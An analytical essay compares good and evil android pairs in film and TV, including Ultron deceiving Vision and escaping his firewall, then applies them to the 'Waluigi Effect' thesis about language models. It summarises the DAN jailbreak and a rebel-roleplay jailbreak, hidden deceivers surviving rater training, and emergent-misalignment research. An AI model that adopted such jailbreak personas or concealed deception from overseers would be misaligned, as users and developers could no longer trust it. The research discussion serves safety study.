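In Fede Álvarez's film *Alien: Romulus* (2024), the android Andy (David Jonsson) changes sides even though he keeps all his memories. He is an old company model whom a miner rescued from the scrap heap and reprogrammed to do what is best for the miner's daughter, Rain (Cailee Spaeny). The miner has since died, and Rain treats Andy as her brother. He stammers, tells her father's bad jokes and doesn't defend himself when people bully him.

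Rain's friends want to steal equipment from an abandoned space station, and they need Andy because the station's systems will recognise a company android. When a lockdown traps some of them with parasites, Andy doesn't have the clearance to end it. The group take a module from the wreck of Rook, the station's science officer, and put it into Andy. Rook is the same model as Ash, and the film-makers recreated Ian Holm's face for him.

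The module gives Andy the clearance he needs and a new purpose, to do what is best for the company. His stammer disappears and he moves with more confidence. Rook wants the company to get a substance extracted from the creatures, and now Andy does too.

Soon afterwards a creature corners Kay, one of the friends, outside a door that Andy controls, and he keeps it shut. Opening it might have let the creature in. Ripley made the same choice when she refused to let Kane back onto the Nostromo, but Ash opened the door. Andy and Ash serve the same company but act in opposite ways, so whether an android opens a door doesn't reliably show whose side it is on.

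Andy might not have saved Kay under his old directive either. Rain's father had told him to do what was best for Rain, who was on the safe side of the door. Andy's gentleness makes him seem good to everyone, but that directive covers only Rain.

Later, when Andy is badly damaged, Rain goes back for him and takes the module out. His stammer and his devotion to her both return, and he shoots a creature that is attacking her. Rain has good reason to think she has her real brother back, but her father had changed Andy's loyalty long before the module did. Since the company built Andy, the module arguably brought him closer to what his makers had intended. If Andy's love for Rain is his own, it is his own even though someone installed it.

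In *Alien: Romulus*, Andy still remembered his years with Rain while the module was installed, and he put the company first anyway, though those years may have made his loyalty to her his own. In this respect he is closer to Data in "Descent" than to Lore in *Picard*.

### Ultron in the attic

Terry Matalas ran the third season of *Picard* and then created *VisionQuest*, which Disney+ released in eight episodes from October 13 to November 10, 2026. Its hero is the former White Vision, who now works in an Edinburgh pub that he and Wanda used to visit. He has the original Vision's memories but no emotional attachment to them. Having those memories has not made him his old self, although Lore became Data by taking on Data's memories.

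At night Vision goes into the Mindspace, a white mansion inside his processors, to consult AIs that Tony Stark made. JARVIS looks after security. FRIDAY, who replaced JARVIS as Stark's assistant, helps Vision with jokes and social life. These AIs are separate programs, unlike a language model's personas, and Vision has copied them into himself to preserve them.

Vision has also kept Ultron. He appeared to destroy Ultron in the woods in *Age of Ultron*, but he had saved a copy and shut it in the attic behind a firewall. Ultron has spent the years since painting and watching television, and has come to understand people better than Vision does. James Spader, who plays Ultron, has called him probably the most human of the AIs in the series.

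Ultron is often right, which makes him difficult for Vision to deal with. He criticises Vision for denying his own feelings. When Vision tells the truth too bluntly and upsets Tommy, a teenager who says he is Vision and Wanda's son, Ultron sees what went wrong. But Ultron has also found a bounty on Vision and secretly told the hunter, Paladin, where Vision lives. The owner of the pub dies in the attack. Vision has to judge each piece of Ultron's advice separately, because he can neither trust him nor simply do the opposite of what he says.

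In the second episode, Vision is dying of gunshot wounds, and JARVIS, his best adviser, deletes his own program to free enough power to save him. Vision's goodness in the films could be traced to JARVIS, but it no longer depends on him, since Vision keeps risking himself for Tommy after JARVIS is gone.

Vision's resistance to Ultron is less secure, and it fails because of his own decisions. In the fourth episode he can't defeat Jocasta, an android with the mind of a dead neuroscientist, so he lets Ultron take over his body. Ultron secretly records the biological data of the last person Jocasta needs it from, then tricks her into killing that person. He then traps Vision in the attic and leaves with Tommy, whom he lets Paladin kidnap.

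In the next episode Vision can get his body back only by lowering the firewall, which will also let Ultron into the outside world. Ultron was easy to contain until Vision needed something from him, but now he persuades Vision to lower the firewall. Vision has a decent motive both times, since he wants to save people and has run out of better options.

### A sitcom for two

Once free, Ultron falls in love with Jocasta. In the finale, Virgil Horton, the scientist who turned her into an android, destroys her. Ultron had been softening towards humanity, but he kills Horton and releases a swarm of nanobots to kill any humans in their path (TV Guide, *VisionQuest Showrunner Terry Matalas on the Finale and the J.I.M. Spin-off*, 2026). The swarm heading for London would kill 9.3 million people in about eight minutes, and only Ultron can turn it off (Gooden, *VISIONQUEST Gave Us ULTRAVISION to Bring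 the Trilogy Full Circle*, 2026).

Vision therefore can't win by destroying him. After a brief fight, Vision traps Ultron's mind in a sitcom called *UltraVision*, where time runs faster than outside. In GamesRadar+'s *VisionQuest finale's UltraVision sequence was a way of "honoring" WandaVision* (2026), Matalas says the plan was to "do the Marvel popcorn, and then surprise with a sitcom."

Ultron is scornful at first, asking, "You think if you bore me long enough, I'll spare the human race?" (Gooden's article mistakenly attributes this line to Vision.) Ultron takes control of the show, speeds it up and drags Vision's friends into it. Vision's core is failing by the time he asks to be alone with Ultron.

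Ultron says that grief is fear, not love. Vision concedes this, although in the most famous line in *WandaVision* the original Vision comforts Wanda by describing grief as love persevering. Ultron concludes that if people have to live with such fear, they are better off dead. Vision admits that the fear has grounds, saying, "Love always leads to loss." But Ultron also remembers Vision telling him in the woods that a thing isn't beautiful because it lasts. Vision admits that they aren't father and son but says that Ultron is still his something, and Ultron stops the swarm.

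Vision hasn't refuted Ultron, and he didn't in the woods either. Since then Ultron has loved someone and lost her, so he knows from experience what Vision was talking about. Vision also treats him as someone in pain, whereas in 2015 Vision noticed the pain and decided that Ultron had to die.

Gooden presents the outcome as a choice and as proof that love survives grief, which is probably how Matalas wants viewers to take it. But Ultron has also realised that the sitcom is burning up both their cores, so he may have wanted to save Vision, or himself.

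Critics disagreed about how well the ending worked. Mathai (2026), in *VisionQuest's Finale Finally Pays Off A Story Marvel Started In Avengers*, thought the finale spectacularly settled the two androids' "plenty of unfinished business". Siede (2026), in *VisionQuest, "Forever"*, found the episode uneven but moving. Just before the premiere, Ryder (2026) had suggested in *VisionQuest Review* that the series might be Marvel's most passionless.

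In The A.V. Club's *Anatomy Of A Finale* (2026), Saloni Gajjar was disappointed to see Ultron try to destroy humanity yet again, and Danette Chavez felt she was watching *WandaVision* a second time. William Hughes didn't much care whether Ultron was redeemed, but he thought the androids' shared grief gave the two best actors something to work with. Gajjar's complaint also has some force within the story, since Ultron had studied people for years and still returned to his old plan as soon as one of them hurt him.

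### Removed, absorbed or overruled

| Story | What decides the conflict | What becomes of the bad character |
|---|---|---|
| *WandaVision* | An argument, then restored memories | Removed: White Vision no longer follows Hayward's order |
| *Picard*, season 3 | Data's memories | Absorbed: Lore becomes part of Data |
| *Alien: Romulus* | A module that people put in and take out | Removed from Andy, though Rook carries on separately |
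| *VisionQuest* | Containment, which fails, then persuasion | Overruled at first, then free in a body of his own |

The writers decided how each of these conflicts would end, so the plots aren't evidence of which method would work on a real AI.

In three stories, the good android or his friends need something from the bad one. Rain's group need Rook's clearance, and when the module comes out, Andy loses his fluent speech along with his loyalty to the company. Vision needs Ultron's cunning in a fight and his insight into people. Data seems livelier for having absorbed Lore. This helps explain why nobody gets rid of the bad character at the start, when it would be safest.

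*WandaVision* is the exception, since Hayward offered White Vision nothing for following his order. White Vision had lost his memories, and he became good again when he got them back.

The outcomes also differ in how easily the danger could return. Anyone with another company module and a few minutes alone with Andy could change his loyalty again, regardless of what he wanted. Hayward blocked Vision's memories once, so presumably someone else could too. Lore can't come back as a separate mind, but if Data has kept Lore's knowledge, only Data's values prevent him from using it as Lore would have.

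Ultron doesn't need anyone to bring him back. After he calls off the attack, he destroys most of the nanobots but keeps some. A scene during the credits shows that he also has Jocasta's data drive.

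## Which trait separates the good machines from the bad

Each story gives a plausible reason why its good android is good, but that reason can fail for another pair. Data's goodness depends on his ethical program, for example, and Vision has nothing like it. One way to compare the five traits is to take each in turn, predict that an android is good if it has the trait and bad if it lacks it, and count how many of the eight androids in the four original pairs are predicted correctly.

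The kind of emotion an android feels can't be reduced to yes or no, so the test starts with the crudest version of the idea, that a good android has no feelings. Data believes something like this when he blames emotions for his attack on La Forge.

The answers below are this report's own coding, based on how each android usually behaves in its main story. For example, Data is coded with his ethical program on, and Ultron is coded as he was before he spent years watching television. "Doubtful" means the films leave the point open or critics disagree about it.

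| Android | Inhibitor | Humility | Loyalty | No ambition | No feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop (good) | Yes: says he can't allow harm | Doubtful: modest, but sure he is safe | Yes: returns for Ripley | Yes: content with his job | Doubtful: seems hurt by slights |
| Ash (bad) | No: only later models have them | No: thinks conscience a defect | Yes: to the company | Yes: just follows his order | Doubtful: cold, with signs of loathing |
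| Data (good) | Doubtful: has a conscience, not a block | Yes: keeps learning from people | Yes: to his crew | No: wants to be human | Yes: none of his own |
| Lore (bad) | Doubtful: the series never settles it | No: thinks he is "too perfect" | No: betrays a colony | No: wants to lead and rule | No: envious and bitter |
| Vision (good) | No: nothing restrains him | Yes: admits he may be a monster | Yes: offers to die for others | Yes: seeks no power | No: comes to love Wanda |
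| Ultron (bad) | No: "no strings" | No: never doubts his verdict | No: turns on his maker | No: wants to replace humanity | No: quick to rage |
| Walter (good) | Doubtful: can't compose, but might harm | Doubtful: defers, but never doubts himself | Yes: to Daniels | Doubtful: may long to create | Doubtful: calls his care duty |
| David (bad) | No: poisons Holloway | No: trusts only his own judgement | Doubtful: served Weyland, betrayed Shaw | No: wants to create life | No: hates his makers |

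A "yes" is correct for a good android and a "no" for a bad one. A doubtful cell could be either, so each trait has a lowest and a highest possible score. Tossing a coin for each android would get four right on average.

| Mark | Correct | Wrong | Doubtful | Score out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 to 8 |
| Loyalty | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 to 7 |
| No ambition | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 to 6 |
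| Inhibitor | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 to 7 |
| No feelings | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 to 7 |

### How the doubtful cells change the scores

Some of the highest scores are impossible because the same reading has to apply to every android. Bishop, Ash and Walter all show small signs of feeling. If those signs are real, Ash's loathing fits the idea that feelings make androids bad, but Bishop and Walter are exceptions, and the score is five. If all three are only imitating people, Bishop and Walter fit but Ash doesn't, and the score is six. A score of seven would require treating the loathing in Ash's stare as real and Bishop's hurt as imitation. Critics also disagree about Walter. PopMatters calls him "blank, baritone and duty-bound", while Film Stories' *Alien: Romulus and 45 years of fascinating androids* puts him on the "gentler, more altruistic side".

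The inhibitor has a similar problem, because it scores seven only if Data has one and Lore doesn't. Data's ethical program could count as an inhibitor on a generous definition, but Grech and colleagues say Lore has one too, and Kunnari leaves open whether he does. The seventh point would have to come from Walter's inability to compose, which doesn't protect anyone.

The score for lack of ambition changes least. Only Walter's cell is in doubt, because Vague Visages disagrees with most viewers and says that he and David "both covet the artistic creativity of man". If that is right, Walter is a second good android with an ambition, after Data, and the score falls to five.

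Humility best separates the good androids from the bad, though its top score depends on a lenient definition. Bishop and Walter plainly don't think they are above the humans around them, but Bishop is quite sure he could never do what Ash did. Humility sorts all eight androids correctly if it only means not looking down on people, and six if it also requires self-doubt.

### What the exceptions rule out

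Vision is the clearest exception to the inhibitor rule, since he is good without an inhibitor. It is harder to judge whether an inhibitor is enough to make an android good, because Bishop is the only one of the eight who clearly has one.

Ash is loyal, has no ambition of his own and seems cold. A company that selected androids for those traits would have chosen him. He shows that loyalty and a lack of ambition, even together, don't make a machine safe to live with.

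Data is an exception in the other direction, because he is good but has always wanted to be more than he is. Grech and colleagues call his desire to be human "arguably unwarranted", since he is already stronger and cleverer than people. This large ambition makes him kinder, because he pursues it by studying his friends and trying to be more like them.

Feelings don't separate the two groups either. The rule that feelings make an android bad fits Lore, David and Ultron, who all have strong feelings and do terrible things, but it fails for Vision, who has feelings and is good. The opposite rule, that feelings make an android good, is even less accurate. It is correct for Vision but wrong for Data, Lore, Ultron and David, so it can be correct for at most four of the androids.

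### Refining the marks

These failures suggest that the marks are too crude. The score for loyalty improves most when the mark depends on whom the android is loyal to. Den of Geek calls Ash a company spy and compares him to the infiltrators that employers use to divide and sabotage their workers. He is loyal to his employer but betrays his crewmates. If only loyalty to the people around an android counts, Ash is no longer loyal, and neither is David, who used Shaw's body for his experiments. The score then rises to eight.

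The change also makes Walter less reassuring. A poster on the fan forum Weyland Uplink suspects that Walter may just follow orders, so the company could program him to do anything, "like ASH". Walter never receives an order like the one Ash obeyed, which put the company's interests above the crew's lives, so his loyalty to Daniels is never tested in this way.

Whether an android's ambition is bad depends on what it wants and who gets hurt. Data's wish harms nobody, and Walter could write a symphony without hurting anyone. Lore, Ultron and David all have plans that require other people to die. Christianity Today finds David most effective as "an incarnation of human technological ambition", which fits, because Weyland also sacrificed other people's lives for his own project. A rule that classes androids as bad if their ambitions require victims is correct for seven of them. Ash is still an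 exception because the ambition he serves is the company's.

The important emotional difference seems to be between care and contempt or resentment. Film Stories describes Bishop as compassionate, Ash as resentful of his crewmates, and David as hating humans far more than Ash does. Sorting the androids by those feelings gives a score of seven or eight, depending on whether Ash's resentment is real.

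Caring for one person isn't enough to make an android good, though. David says he loved Shaw. In *VisionQuest*, Ultron loves Jocasta, and his grief for her nearly wipes out London. An android's feelings about strangers, and about people it finds foolish or weak, matter more to most of its potential victims than its feelings about someone it loves.

These higher scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each refinement came after its exceptions were known, and it is easy to add a condition that accounts for Ash. The similarity of these conditions is more interesting. Rules based on loyalty, ambition or emotion all work better once they include some concern for the people nearby.

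### People it could despise

That concern suggests a single rule, that a good android values people it could despise. All eight androids have grounds for contempt, since they are stronger than humans, and most are also smarter and will live longer. Ripley insults Bishop as soon as she learns he is an android. Vision hears Ultron's whole case against humanity and accepts much of it.

David has much the same evidence about humans as Vision but judges them the opposite way. *The image of a synthetic in the Alien franchise* (Stolbova, 2022), a Russian philosophical study, traces how this happens. Weyland treats humans as the standard that David falls short of, but the longer David deals with them, the more flaws he finds and the less he respects them. By *Covenant* he regards them as a dying species that deserves no second chance.

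The rule is correct for all eight androids if they are judged by their conduct. Under the stricter standard used for humility, it is correct for six, no better than humility, because of the same two androids. Bishop might save people because his inhibitor forces him to, and Walter because it is his duty, so their rescues don't prove that either of them values anyone.

The rule does cover a case that humility misses, the modest machine that cares nothing for people.

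A more serious worry is that the rule is circular. In these stories a good android is mostly one that protects people, and "values people" can mean little more than "tends to protect them". If the only evidence that Vision values people is that he saved them, then saying he values them doesn't explain why he saved them.

The rule can explain an android's behavior if there is separate evidence of what the android values. Lore privately sneers at Wesley Crusher before viewers learn that he plans to feed the crew to the Crystalline Entity, so an attentive viewer could have predicted his crime from his contempt. Bishop's patience with people who dislike him is also evidence separate from his rescues. Ash reveals much less in advance, because he is a polite colleague for most of the film. The crew already know what he is by the time he admits to despising conscience.

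Even with good evidence, the rule "values people whom it could despise" is not a full explanation. It describes the character an engineer should aim for, but not how to build it. Data valued La Forge for years and stopped when Lore switched off his ethical program. Something in his software made it possible for him to value people, and an engineer would need to know what it was.

### Why four pairs can't settle it

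A much simpler rule, that the good android is the newer of the two, sorts all eight androids correctly without any doubtful cells. Bishop is a later model than Ash, Soong built Data after Lore, Vision wakes up after Ultron, and Walter replaced David. Someone who knew only these pairs would have better evidence for newness as the distinguishing trait than for any of the five marks, even though nobody thinks that being new makes a machine kind.

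Being newer separates the good android from the bad one only within each pair. Stolbova orders the *Alien* films by when they are set, which puts Ash in 2122, eighteen years after Walter. If later models were always better, Ash would be safer than Walter, but he is more dangerous.

Other shallow cues separate the good androids from the bad nearly as well. Writers call the bad android a villain or an evil twin, and even scholars do this. Kunnari quotes one who describes Lore as Data's "sociopathic 'evil twin'". The label is always correct because the writers already know how the story ends, so it is useless for judging an android nobody has written about. Trust is also an unreliable cue without hindsight. CinemaBlend's *All The Synthetics From The Alien Franchise* ranks Bishop, Andy and Walter above the others as companions on a mission, but it relies on knowing what each android does in the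 films. Daniels lacks that knowledge at the end of *Covenant* and trusts David because she thinks he is Walter.

Comparing several pairs rules out some cues. Lore boasts about using contractions in a scene Memory Alpha recounts, but contractions don't identify the bad machines, because Bishop, a good android, says "I'm not stupid". Upbringing isn't a complete explanation either. Kunnari cites the scholar Sue Short, who considered Picard's example the most significant influence on Data, and complains that Short doesn't apply the same reasoning to Lore, whose only father figure was Soong. Upbringing could explain the difference between Data and Lore, and perhaps between Walter and David. But Ash's crewmates treated him as one of them, and Ultron attacked JARVIS within minutes of waking, before anyone had time to mistreat him.

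Many irrelevant details would separate the good androids from the bad in all four pairs by chance. Suppose that the twins in every pair have hair of different lengths, and that either twin is equally likely to have the shorter hair. The chance that the good twin has the shorter hair in all four pairs is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in 16. A viewer who tested 50 guesses of this kind would expect about three to hold for every pair. Fiction offers plenty of differences to test. The New Republic finds three contrasts in a single scene between David and Walter: love and duty, beauty and function, ancestor and inheritor.

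Many more rules fit the androids if a rule can combine marks. Five yes-or-no marks can occur in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and eight androids can show at most eight of them. Even if every doubtful cell had a firm answer, and no good android matched a bad one on all five marks, at least 24 combinations would not appear. A rule could call each of those good or bad and still be correct about all eight androids, so at least 2²⁴ rules, almost 17 million, would fit. Most are very complicated. A sensible learner would prefer a simple rule, but "humble", "values people" and "newer" are all simple, so experiments would be needed to find out which of them a language model would pick up.

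More stories would help if they included enough good machines. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. It used a language model to recall decisions by robots and AIs in fiction and in books about AI, then label what was wrong with the bad ones. The labels cover 13,058 moments in 783 works, and the full list of works includes *Alien*, *Aliens*, *Prometheus*, *Covenant*, *Age of Ultron* and the second part of "Descent".

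Lack of empathy was the most common description of how the machines misbehaved, at 18.4%, followed by deception at 12.0%, while disobedience made up only 1.5%. This agrees with the refined marks, in which concern for people matters far more than obedience. The reasons given for the misbehavior fit these characters less well. The most common was misinterpreted instructions, at 14.8%, which is certainly not true of Ash. Neither ambition nor resentment is among the 20 most common reasons, although the stories of Lore, Ultron and David depend on them.

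These figures can't show which trait separates good machines from bad, because they cover only bad decisions. If good machines lacked empathy just as often, a lack of empathy wouldn't distinguish the two. The labels also depend on the model's recall of the stories, and Sermanet and colleagues warn that some of its output is made up. One entry has Data "introducing negative emotions to Hugh", a young Borg, in the episode "I, Borg", which doesn't happen there. It sounds more like what Lore, Data's bad twin, does to Data in "Descent", so the entry may have confused the two.

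### Andy and White Vision

Andy and White Vision are useful for testing the rules because the rules were not based on either of them. Each is good at one time and dangerous at another, which gives four test cases.

Newness is not a reliable sign of a good machine, because Andy, an old model from a scrap heap, becomes dangerous when Rain's friends upgrade him. Loyalty is a poor sign too. Andy is equally loyal before and after the upgrade, first to Rain and then to the company. White Vision is dangerous while he obeys Hayward and stops being dangerous when he no longer obeys anyone. Loyalty therefore gives the right answer in only one of these four cases, Andy before the upgrade.

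The idea that good androids have no feelings also fits one case in four. Andy is affectionate when he is good and cold when he isn't. White Vision, whose memories returned without his emotions, is unfeeling throughout. Inhibitors and lack of ambition don't separate the good versions of these two androids from the bad ones, because neither trait changes.

Viewers who think Andy is good because he does as Rain tells him have mistaken obedience for humility, which makes humility a less convincing answer than it first seems. Eden (2025), in *Alien: Romulus and the Problematic Saviour*, points out that the upgraded Andy is more intelligent, moves better and defers less to Rain. But Eden also calls the earlier Andy submissive, and suggests that the upgrade could count as an assertion of his individuality. Rain first planned to settle on a planet that bans androids, where Andy's loyalty to her would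 have got him shut down. Eden is uneasy about a film in which a white heroine decides what is best for a black android who depends on her.

White Vision also makes it hard to use humility to separate the good machines from the bad, because he admits that he may have misunderstood his orders while he is still trying to carry them out.

Valuing people works fairly well as the dividing trait for White Vision. Under Hayward's orders he shows no concern for anyone, and later he risks his life for Tommy. The trait is harder to apply to Andy. Rook, whose module he carries, says humans are "simply too fragile" for space and wants to replace them with something tougher. The upgraded Andy serves that plan, but when he refuses to open the door for Kay, he is weighing her life against those of the people beside him, which isn't contempt. Before the upgrade, Andy is gentle with everybody, but his directive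 covers only Rain.

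## 2023: the argument that a good character brings its opposite

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) argues that teaching a language model to play a good character may also make that character's evil twin easy to elicit. It appeared in March on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers post. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which the hero's brother Luigi has a nasty counterpart called Waluigi. By May the term had appeared in the general press, in an article by Fortune (2023).

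Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. A "luigi" is a character who really has the property, and a "waluigi" is one who only pretends to. The claim assumes that any prompt fits several possible characters, and that the model's continuation blends them, giving more weight to those that fit best. Each new line changes the weights, much as a viewer of *Alien* revises their opinion of Ash.

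Nardo gives the example of a chatbot named Bob, whose prompt has him declare that croissants are terrible. Bob might mean it, or he might live under a breakfast tyranny and be hiding his love of croissants from the police. Nardo argues that the model's output contains both Bobs, for three reasons.

### Broken rules, changed signs and villains

Rules in text tend to appear near descriptions of people breaking them. A law against motorbike gangs, for example, suggests that there are gangs. By the same logic, a prompt insisting that a chatbot never lies could make a lie more likely. Bishop's announcement that he cannot harm a human makes anyone who remembers Ash suspect that he might, and *Aliens* plays on that suspicion when the dropship disappears. But Bishop keeps his word, so the training data of a model trained on *Aliens* also includes an example of a rule being kept. Nardo doesn't measure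 whether rules are more often broken or kept in text.

The next reason is that specifying the opposite character takes much less information once a prompt has specified the good one. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its direction and strength. ChatGPT might be polite at +0.8, racist at −0.7 and deceitful at −0.2. The traits are complicated ideas, but each sign is only a plus or a minus. If a model gives a character the probability *p*, picking out that character takes −log₂ *p* bits of information, which is about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million character. Once a prompt has picked out a character with five traits, five more bits are enough to choose all five signs again.

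Data and Lore fit this quite well. A description of Data has to say that he is an android built by Soong, that he has great strength and a quick mind, and that he is fascinated by humans and values their lives. Reversing the last trait gives most of Lore. Soong said much the same when he put the difference down to "a bit of programming". But Lore's charm and envy would still have to be added, and his strength and intelligence stay as they are in Data.

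Starting from a good character also helps less when the model already knows its evil twin. After pretraining on pages about *Star Trek*, a model can play Lore when given only his name, so a user who wants Lore doesn't need to start with Data.

Nardo's last reason is that stories pair protagonists with antagonists. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and want a simple family life, while Cruella De Vil hates dogs and wants money and fur. Someone who knew only the couple could guess much about Cruella by reversing their traits, and a model trained on many stories can do the same. Nardo half-jokingly calls a language model "a structural narratologist", meaning someone who studies the patterns that plots share. Brent Spiner made this kind of guess when he proposed an evil twin for Data.

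But Lore is a separate character, and Data stays good. A model that has learned to pair heroes with villains would predict a villain somewhere in the story. In a conversation with an AI assistant, the villain could be the user, a rival machine or the company that owns both machines. To predict that the Assistant itself will turn out bad, the model needs stories like Ash's, in which the helpful colleague was the enemy all along.

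Nardo's practical evidence was jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. The best known, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), produced a rebellious character who ignored OpenAI's policies. Nardo's own method was to talk to the chatbot as a fellow rebel who had come to free it. Jailbreaks show that a model can still play the opposite of its usual character. They are weaker evidence that training a good character made the opposite easier to bring out, because a model fresh from pretraining will play a villain without any trick.

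### One bad act

Nardo added a bolder conjecture, that the longer a conversation runs, the more likely it is to end with the waluigi in control. Good behaviour never rules out a deceiver, who can do anything an honest character would do, but a single bad act permanently rules out an honest character, who would never act badly. When David impersonates Walter, for example, no amount of help could prove to Daniels that he is Walter, but his failure to answer one question about her cabin proves that he isn't.

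Nardo cited Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft had put into its Bing search engine, as evidence. In a published list of its worst conversations, Sydney turned rude and never went back to being polite. Someone had picked those conversations for their rudeness, so we can't learn from them how often a conversation goes wrong.

Some simple arithmetic separates what is right in the conjecture from what is wrong. Suppose that at the start the character is honest with a probability of 90% and a hidden deceiver with a probability of 10%. The deceiver shows itself with a probability of 2% on each turn, and the honest character never misbehaves. The chance that a deceiver is still hidden after *n* turns is 0.98ⁿ, which gives two formulas:

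- Chance of a bad act by turn *n* = 0.1 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)
- Deceiver's share after *n* good turns = 0.1 × 0.98ⁿ ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.98ⁿ)

| Turns | Chance of a bad act by then | Deceiver's share if every turn was good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 9.8% | 0.2% |

A bad act at any point raises the deceiver's share to 100%, so Nardo is right that it is decisive. But each good turn is slight evidence of honesty, and the evidence accumulates. However long the conversation lasts, the chance of a bad act never exceeds the original 10%, because in the other 90% of cases there is no deceiver.

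Readers raised this objection under the post. One gave an example in which the two characters start out equally likely and the chance of ever seeing a bad act levels off at 50%. Nardo came to agree that the turns "aren't inevitable" and admitted to being too dramatic.

One bad act is decisive only if good characters never slip. Data turns on his friends in "Descent", but a viewer who concluded that he had been Lore all along would be wrong. If the honest character in the example misbehaves once in a thousand turns, a bad act after 50 good ones raises the deceiver's share of the probability to only about 46%.

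### When the good turns drop out of view

Some readers defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, so the earliest turns of a long conversation fall outside it. Suppose the window holds 50 turns. The deceiver's share then can't fall below 3.9%, however long the good behaviour has lasted, and the risk of a bad act stays at just under 0.08% per turn. Over the next 1,000 turns that adds up to about 54%, and over a long enough conversation it approaches certainty.

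The defence works only for conversations many times longer than the window. It also assumes that the character stays bad once exposed, as Ash does, because bad acts drop out of the window too. If the deceiver goes back to behaving well, then 50 turns later the bad act is no longer in the window and the share is 3.9% again. Nardo also noted that a model can get stuck in states unrelated to villainy, such as repeating one word endlessly.

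The readers disagreed about whether any of this explained real chatbots. One recalled characters turning bad sooner than the size of the context window would suggest. Another had never seen it happen and suspected that people were sharing only the striking cases.

Nardo also believed that post-training could not remove hidden deceivers. In the usual method, human raters score a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A deceiver who gives the same good replies as an honest character gets the same scores, so training doesn't remove it. Nardo concluded that the method was "irreparably inadequate" for making AI safe. A critic replied that, with equal scores, training shouldn't strengthen the deceiver relative to the honest character either. In the example above, raters would penalise a deceiver who slipped on 2% of turns. One who never slipped during training would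 keep its 10% share, which is still a reason to worry, but a smaller one than Nardo's conclusion implies.

### Which opposite?

A character can have more than one opposite, although the phrase "exact opposite" implies only one. If Data lost his regard for human life and gained some vanity, he would resemble Lore. If he stayed calm and dutiful but put an employer's secret order above his shipmates, he would be much closer to Ash. If he lost his precision, patience and perfect memory, he would resemble a careless human who means no harm. A developer worried that a model trained to be like Data could become its opposite would have to watch for all three, and a test for Lore's contempt might miss a model that is polite like Ash or one that is merely careless.

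An experiment from 2025 suggests that when models go bad, they do more than reverse their training. Researchers trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write insecure code, and the models became nasty in ways unrelated to code. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a newsletter article about the result, jokes that they "become their evil twin", but also observes that they went beyond reversing what post-training had taught them and displayed "general stereotypical evilness". That sounds more like a stock villain from their pretraining data than the Assistant's opposite.

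Later work on the same phenomenon supports part of Nardo's case. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) traced the bad character in one model to a single direction in its internal activity, so a small internal change can bring in a very different character. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2026) restored good behaviour by training an affected model on just a few hundred harmless examples, so a model that has gone bad can evidently recover, at least when developers can retrain it.

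### Later reassessments

Nardo's post is now mostly of historical interest, though the idea that models simulate characters has lasted, and Marks and colleagues built their 2026 theory on it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, put the effect itself into mathematical form. They treat a model as a blend of component characters. Each component *i* gives an outcome *o* the probability *Pᵢ(o)* and has a weight *βᵢ*, and the weights add up to one. The blend is

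*P(o)* ∝ *P₁(o)*^*β₁* × *P₂(o)*^*β₂* × … × *Pₙ(o)*^*βₙ*

Raising Luigi's weight pushes the model's output towards what Luigi favours. Developers often limit how far training may move a model, so that it keeps its existing abilities. Suppose the extra weight would shift the output by 0.10 in Luigi's direction, but the limit allows only 0.04. The other components then have to cancel at least 0.06. Waluigi, the component opposed to Luigi, can do this by gaining weight.

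Lee and colleagues interpret the theorem as a proof that strengthening Luigi strengthens Waluigi. The result depends heavily on the limit on how much the model can change. If developers let it change by the full 0.10, nothing has to be cancelled. Friendly components can also do the cancelling by losing weight, and then Waluigi needn't grow. Lee and colleagues caution that the components need not match any persona a researcher could find inside a real model. They also prove that, for the same small amount of change, bringing Waluigi out on purpose and then suppressing him reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone.

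*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of Nardo's claim about long conversations. It measured how far three models' internal activity moved from their usual Assistant persona during conversations of up to 15 turns with AI-simulated users. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The number of turns can't be the main cause, since all four kinds of conversation could run equally long.

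A model's position depended much more on the user's latest message than on where the model had been a turn earlier, so it didn't appear to get stuck after drifting, either. A model can also move away from the Assistant without becoming its opposite. The personas of an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers.

These results count against a general slide into villainy, but they wouldn't reveal a rare and sudden turn. With the numbers used earlier, only 2.6% of conversations would have gone bad within 15 turns, and two or three such cases would barely change an average over 100 conversations.

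Some long conversations settle into a stable state, but not necessarily a bad one. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. Each model settled into its own recognisable style whatever the topic, even when neither copy had a side to defend. When two different models debated, some pulled their partners towards their own style much more strongly than others did. Ko and Geiping also cite an earlier finding by Anthropic about two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking freely. More than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, a state that Anthropic named "spiritual bliss".

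## 2025: experiments on good and bad characters in the same model

In *The Terminator* (1984), a machine in human form travels back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a machine of the same model, with the same face, protects her son. The two machines are twins in the same sense as David and Walter, and an experiment from December 2025 used them to test what a language model does when given only one of the two.

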